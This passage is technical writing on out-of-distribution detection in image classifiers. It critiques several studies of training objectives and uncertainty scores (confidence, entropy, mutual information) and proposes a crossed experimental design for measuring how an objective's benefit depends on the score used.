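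Anumasa and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to the disagreement term, but the training batches also differed. According to their supplement, the cross-entropy heads trained on separately shuffled batches and the new heads on shared ones. The standard deviations also understate the uncertainty in the smaller gains. The averages cover all ten ways of choosing three of the same five networks, so the ten results are not independent.

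### The cost of disagreement on familiar inputs

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that encouraging disagreement often makes ensembles of large networks less accurate. They trained 574 ensembles using four measures of diversity, one of which is exactly MI, and varied how strongly the loss encouraged or discouraged diversity. Unlike the objectives above, these losses applied the diversity term to all training inputs.

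Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it harmed 61% of the ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with moderate encouragement of diversity and 70.2% with strong encouragement. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as good or better.

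Large networks are confident and correct on most familiar inputs. When every network in an ensemble gives the correct class a probability near 1, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes less confident in that class. Abe and colleagues found that encouraging diversity during training increased disagreement mostly on test images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Small networks make more errors and more uncertain predictions, which leaves more room for useful disagreement.

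These experiments measured accuracy and loss, not OOD detection, so they do not contradict the gains on satellite images. But they point to a risk for MI. Extra disagreement on familiar inputs raises MI on those inputs, so AUROC improves only if MI on OOD inputs rises enough to compensate.

Rubinstein and colleagues selected one ensemble for detecting corrupted ImageNet images, a covariate shift. Its five networks predicted five different classes for practically every image, clean or corrupted. Its diversity score separated clean images from heavily corrupted ones with an AUROC of 89.4%, but its classification accuracy was 1.0%. The spiking heads were trained with a loss that rewarded disagreement only on blurred images, so their accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of that of the cross-entropy heads.

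### Expected effects by objective

The table gives the expected change in AUROC relative to ordinary cross-entropy training. "Measured" means an experiment compared the score with and without the objective. "Derived" means the entry follows only from the loss, and the experiments described here have not confirmed it.

| Objective | Confidence | Predictive entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform predictions on outliers | Better (measured) | Better (derived) | Uncertain, and often worse if all networks approach uniform (derived) |
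| Energy training on outliers | Little change (derived) | Little change (derived) | Little change for an ensemble (derived) |
| Prior Networks with OOD examples | Better (measured) | Better (measured) | Better than dropout on clean CIFAR-10 images (measured) |
| Evidential losses without OOD examples | Not determined by the loss (derived) | Not determined by the loss (derived) | Not determined by the loss (derived) |
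| Disagreement on difficult training images | Slightly better (measured) | Better (derived) | Better (derived), though the only reported value is near chance |
| Disagreement on blurred images | Better (measured) | Better (measured) | Better (measured) |
| Disagreement on all training images | Uncertain (derived) | Uncertain (derived) | Uncertain, because MI also rises on ID inputs (derived) |

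## Measuring the benefit of an objective under three scores

Researchers usually report the benefit of a training objective as the difference in AUROC between networks trained with it and without it. They compute both AUROCs from the same score, and the measured benefit can change if they use another score. Mitros and Mac Namee ran a small test that shows this for confidence, entropy and MI.

### Three classes and four displaced clusters

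The training data came from three Gaussian distributions, one for each class, and the OOD test points came from four Gaussians in other places. Mitros and Mac Namee trained a three-layer network on this data with plain cross-entropy, with cross-entropy and test-time dropout, and with two losses of their own, ContReg and ContRank. All four versions classified the ID test points with 100% accuracy. The table gives AUROC percentages.

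| Method | Confidence | Entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.64 | 61.61 | 63.62 |
| Cross-entropy with test-time dropout | 75.14 | 73.63 | 73.56 |
| ContReg | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| ContRank | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Gain from dropout | 13.50 | 12.02 | 9.94 |

The gain from dropout is about a third larger under confidence than under mutual information. The best score also changes, from mutual information on the plain network to confidence on the dropout network.

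ContReg and ContRank leave no room for such differences. ContReg's gain is 38.35 points under confidence and 36.37 under MI, but this 1.98-point gap was already present in the plain network's results. This test can't separate the scores or the two losses, though a harder one might.

Both networks minimise cross-entropy, so the dropout gain is not the effect of a new objective. Test-time dropout changes both how the network is trained and how it predicts. Running the same trained network once with all its units on would show how much of the gain comes from training alone. The plain network makes only one prediction per input, so its MI can't measure disagreement. If the dropout network's MI does measure it, the 9.94-point difference in the MI column is between two different quantities.

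It is also hard to say how stable these numbers are, because the paper mentions no repeated runs and gives no standard deviations. There are only four OOD clusters, so their positions matter a lot. If the clusters are equally large, the AUROC is the average of the four per-cluster AUROCs, and a gain of 13.5 points could come from a gain of 54 points on one cluster and none on the other three.

### The ContReg and ContRank losses

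ContReg adds one term to cross-entropy:

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln p_y(x_{\text{ID}})\bigr] + \lambda \cos(p_{\text{ID}}, p_{\text{OOD}})$$

The cosine of two lists of numbers is their dot product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. For two lists of class probabilities, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. Mitros and Mac Namee want to increase the angle between ID and OOD predictions, which means lowering the cosine.

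In the loss, $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ are the highest class probabilities of an ID and an OOD training input, the same values that serve as the confidence score. Taken literally, the added term has no effect, because the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1.

The formula makes more sense with complete predicted distributions, but its sign then rewards confident predictions on OOD inputs, because they lower the cosine. Suppose there are three equally common classes and the network is certain about every ID input. The average cosine is 0.58 if the OOD prediction is uniform and 0.33 if it is certain of one class. A negative $\lambda$ would reward uniform predictions, and Mitros and Mac Namee mention $\lambda = -1$ as a special case. Since confidence separated their OOD points almost perfectly, the loss they ran probably differs from the printed description.

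ContRank is easier to interpret. It drops cross-entropy and adds up three terms:

$$\max\bigl(0, \gamma + \cos(p_{\text{ID}}, p_{\text{OOD}})\bigr) + \lambda_1 \sum \left|p_{\text{OOD}} - \tfrac{1}{K}\right| + \lambda_2 \sum \bigl\|y\,p_{\text{ID}} - \alpha\bigr\|_2$$

The first term penalises similar predictions on ID and OOD inputs, with a margin $\gamma$. The second pulls the confidence on OOD inputs towards $1/K$, its lowest possible value. With $K = 3$ classes, the penalty is 0.57 for an OOD confidence of 0.9 and 0.07 for one of 0.4. The third term pulls the probability of the correct class towards a chosen value $\alpha$, which Mitros and Mac Namee describe as the desired ID accuracy.

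If this term reaches zero, the prediction is uniform, which improves both the confidence and entropy scores. Until then, the term acts only on confidence. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give it the same value, although their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats. A comparison that uses only confidence would therefore evaluate ContRank on the quantity it was trained to change.

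Both losses need OOD examples during training. For the Gaussian test, the paper does not specify where these came from. If they came from the same four clusters as the test points, the 99.99% result only shows that a network can learn to separate seven clusters. The plain and dropout networks were trained without OOD examples.

### The same losses on photographs

Mitros and Mac Namee also trained a WideResNet, a 28-layer convolutional network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. They tested each trained network on three other datasets. A chart compares cross-entropy with ContReg under confidence, entropy and MI. They describe the result as a large improvement over the confidence baseline, except when a network trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect CIFAR-10 or LSUN images.

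Their tables give numbers for confidence and entropy but not for MI. Each entry below shows the AUROC with cross-entropy, then with ContReg.

| Training images | OOD images | Confidence | Gain | Entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.15 → 92.23 | 6.08 | 86.27 → 92.74 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 88.54 → 92.44 | 3.90 | 88.83 → 93.11 | 4.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.41 → 72.94 | −0.47 | 78.25 → 74.04 | −4.21 |
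| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.44 → 99.68 | 28.24 | 81.52 → 99.76 | 18.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.38 → 70.50 | −4.88 | 77.22 → 71.39 | −5.83 |

On SVHN, ContReg's benefit seems to be ten points larger under confidence than under entropy. Nearly all of this difference comes from the baselines, since ContReg's two values differ by only 0.08 points. The two baselines probably come from different networks. Mitros and Mac Namee describe the confidence comparison as based on published results, while the entropy baseline is the plain network that Mitros and colleagues had trained a year earlier. Ten points is also far more than the usual difference between confidence and entropy on a single network.

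The SVHN result is also weak because the CIFAR-100 network apparently used SVHN images as its OOD training data. It detected SVHN almost perfectly but did worse than the baseline on the other two collections. Mitros and Mac Namee suggest that OOD training data lose their value when their features overlap with those of the ID data. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to recognise digits, which doesn't help it detect images of bedrooms or trucks.

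In-distribution accuracy also fell, from 95.06% to 90.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.44% to 72.78% on CIFAR-100. ContRank reached 64.32% on CIFAR-100. These networks differ from the baseline in how well they learned the known classes, so the AUROC differences do not isolate their response to unfamiliar inputs.

The study also includes a useful control, which adds an $\ell_1$ term, apparently ContRank's penalty on OOD confidence, to ordinary cross-entropy. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, its accuracy was almost the same as ContReg's (90.66%), and its entropy score had an AUROC of 95.74% on CIFAR-100 images and 95.31% on LSUN images, both better than ContReg's. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, ContReg was better than the control on the two collections that apparently neither had used in training, but both methods were worse than plain cross-entropy. Much of ContReg's gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come simply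 from training on OOD images, and little from the cosine.

The benefit of dropout also depended on the loss. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 used entropy to detect CIFAR-10 images, dropout raised AUROC from 78.25% to 80.70% with cross-entropy but lowered it from 74.04% to 68.25% with ContReg. If a study changes the loss and the inference method together, readers can't tell which of them helped.

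### Four losses with their own scores

Repeated runs and a common benchmark remove some of these problems. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four losses that don't use OOD data. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss on each of three image datasets.

Besides cross-entropy, they tested prototype loss, which gives each class a point in the network's feature space, called its prototype. The closer an input's features are to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that class. A second term in the loss pulls the features of training images towards the prototype of their class.

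Triplet loss compares an image with one of the same class and one of another class. If the squared distances between their features are $d_+$ and $d_-$ respectively, the loss is $\max(0, d_+ - d_- + 1)$. For example, the loss is 0.3 when $d_+ = 0.5$ and $d_- = 1.2$, and it is zero when $d_-$ exceeds $d_+$ by at least 1. The network outputs features, not class probabilities, and a new image gets the label of the training image whose features are nearest.

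Average-precision loss ranks the training images by their output for each class and is lower when images of that class rank first. If the top three outputs for "cat" belong to a cat, a dog and a cat, in that order, and there are no other cats, the precision is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second. The average is 0.83, so the loss is 0.17.

For cross-entropy and prototype loss, Genç and colleagues used either confidence or entropy as the OOD score, whichever had the higher AUROC on separate validation images. They used entropy for average-precision loss and the distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss. The table gives means over five runs, in percent.

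| Training images | Loss | Score | ID accuracy | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 | 90.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | Entropy | 95.06 | 87.87 | 91.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | Entropy | 94.93 | 88.80 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | Distance | 93.56 | 88.85 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | Entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 | 80.46 |
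| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | Confidence | 78.18 | 79.95 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | Entropy | 77.21 | 79.32 | 77.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | Distance | 69.00 | 76.95 | 80.50 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | Entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | Confidence | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | Entropy | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | Distance | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |

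The fairest comparison is between cross-entropy and average-precision loss, because both were scored with entropy and their ID accuracies differ by at most 0.11 points. Average-precision loss was better on CIFAR-10, by 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 1.4 on far-OOD images, but worse on the other two collections, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. So the better loss depends on the training data, even when the score is the same. It is unknown whether the two losses would rank in the same order under confidence.

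For the other losses, Genç and colleagues warn that their results reflect both the objective and the score paired with it. They argue that each loss has a natural score and that developers would use the two together, so the table is useful for choosing a complete system. But with triplet loss on ImageNet-200, accuracy fell by 18 points and near-OOD AUROC by 9, and the table can't show whether another score would have recovered some of the lost AUROC.

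The scores selected for each objective give some evidence that an objective's benefit depends on the score used to measure it. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, entropy did better than confidence on the validation images after cross-entropy training, but confidence did better after prototype training. Replacing cross-entropy with prototype loss must therefore have looked more favourable under confidence than under entropy on those images. The paper reports AUROCs only for the selected scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

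Confidence and entropy may not suit prototype loss very well. The probability of class $k$ is proportional to $e^{-\tau \|f - m_k\|^2}$, where $f$ is the input's feature vector, $m_k$ is the prototype, and $\tau$ sets how sharp the probabilities are. Expanding the square gives a factor $e^{-\tau\|f\|^2}$ that is the same for every class and cancels out. Suppose there are two prototypes on a line, at 0 and 10, and $\tau$ is 0.1. An input at 100 is far from both, but the classifier assigns it to the class at 10 with near certainty. Confidence and entropy therefore fail to identify this input as unusual, although the distance to the nearest prototype would.

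Average-precision loss has a different weakness. In its exact form, it depends only on how the images are ranked for each class. Multiplying all the outputs by ten would leave the loss unchanged but make the softmax predictions much more confident, and can change which images have higher entropy. The loss therefore does not determine the score used to evaluate it, although the approximation used in training may limit how much that score can vary.

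### The best score for each training method

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier combined three training methods with about twenty scores, which is much closer to testing every method with every score. ConfidNet trains an ordinary classifier, then a second network that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In DeVries and Taylor's method, the network also outputs a confidence value. During training, low confidence shifts the prediction partway toward the correct label but adds a penalty to the loss. Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" option to the known classes and treats each prediction as a bet.

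The study computed each score with and without test-time dropout, using 50 passes. The scores did not include mutual information. Detection is measured by the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the average, over all thresholds, of how often a system accepts an input and gets it wrong. Lower values are better.

The effect of dropout depended on the number of classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, dropout improved the best AUGRC on only one of eight OOD collections. For networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it improved the best AUGRC on all eight, for example from 219.98 to 215.73 on CIFAR-100 images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to the epistemic uncertainty that dropout captures.

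Their table does not establish that explanation, because it lists only the best result for each collection, with and without dropout. The two results can come from different scores and different training methods. On five of Tiny ImageNet's eight OOD collections, the best training method differed with and without dropout. Without MI, there is also no direct measure of whether disagreement between the passes helped.

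Listing only the best result also makes it look better than it is. If equally good scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty would appear, on average, about 1.9 points better than its true value, and the best of two about 0.6 points better. The errors of real scores are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but an objective tested with more scores still has an unfair advantage.

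The study's statistical tests rank the scores within each combination of data and training method, then average the ranks. The average ranks show which scores do well across training methods, but not whether the benefit of a training method depends on the score.

### A crossed design

Measuring how much an objective helps under each score requires testing every objective with every score. All three scores should come from the same predictions. If MI comes from an ensemble of five networks, confidence and entropy should use that ensemble's averaged prediction, and the cross-entropy baseline should be an ensemble too. The measured gain then excludes the effects of averaging and of changing how MI is calculated.

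The whole procedure should be repeated with new random seeds. For ensembles, this takes a lot of training, since five repetitions of a five-member ensemble require 25 networks per objective. Genç and colleagues already had five networks for every loss and collection. Combining these into one ensemble would have given MI for the three losses that produce probabilities, with no extra training. However, it would have given only a single value each, so there would be no estimate of its variation.

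The two objectives should give similar ID accuracy, or the report should at least show how much accuracy falls under the new one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare OOD images only with ID images that the network classifies correctly, so that finding ordinary errors doesn't improve a score's result. But when two objectives differ in accuracy, this rule removes more of the difficult ID images from the weaker network's test, which gives that network an advantage. Using only the ID images that both networks classify correctly avoids this.

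If the new objective uses OOD examples, the baseline should use them too, for example through outlier exposure. The test should then include OOD collections that neither network was trained on. Several such collections are better than one, since the Gaussian clusters and the CIFAR-100 results both show how much results can depend on the choice of collection.

Nobody should choose a score by its results on the test OOD data. Genç and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation images, although these came from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images. With only three scores, it is simpler to report all of them.

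### Calculating an interaction

Let $A_{o,s}$ be the AUROC of objective $o$ under score $s$, with $o = 0$ for the baseline and $o = 1$ for the alternative. The gain under score $s$ is $A_{1,s} - A_{0,s}$. The interaction between two scores $s$ and $t$ is the difference between their gains:

$$I = (A_{1,s} - A_{0,s}) - (A_{1,t} - A_{0,t})$$

For dropout in the Gaussian test, with confidence as $s$ and MI as $t$, this is

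$$I = (75.14 - 61.64) - (73.56 - 63.62) = 13.50 - 9.94 = 3.56$$

Dropout therefore helped confidence by 3.56 points more than it helped MI. Without this interaction, MI would also have gained 13.50 points and reached 77.12%. Dropout helped confidence by 1.48 points more than entropy, and entropy by 2.08 points more than MI.

Comparing the scores within each method gives the same number. MI was 1.98 points better than confidence on the plain network and 1.58 points worse with dropout, a difference of 3.56 points. The interaction can be more stable than the gain itself because a seed that lowers all of one network's scores equally doesn't change the differences between them.

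Suppose every AUROC has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, and the two scores of a network have a correlation of $\rho$. With $n$ independently trained networks per method, the standard errors are

$$\text{gain: } \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{interaction: } 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The Gaussian test gives no value for $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 3.43 points, as found for entropy on CIFAR-10 networks tested against SVHN, the standard error of a gain is 4.9 points with one network per method. The standard error of the interaction is then 1.5 points if $\rho$ is 0.95, but 4.9 if $\rho$ is 0.5. Five networks per method would reduce these three standard errors to 2.2, 0.7 and 2.2 points. An interaction of 3.56 points could be clear evidence or mostly noise, depending on $\rho$, and we can't tell which from a single run.

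Results on photographs suggest that the sign of the interaction isn't fixed either. In the earlier study by Mitros and colleagues, dropout's average gain in AUROC over the plain network was larger under MI (6.2%) than under confidence (2.6%). These are relative gains, and the baseline's MI is again unclear. The ranking of the methods also depended on the score. SWAG, which samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights visited during training, had the largest gain under confidence (6.1%) and entropy (6.6%), but only the third largest under MI (5.3%), behind Prior Networks and dropout.
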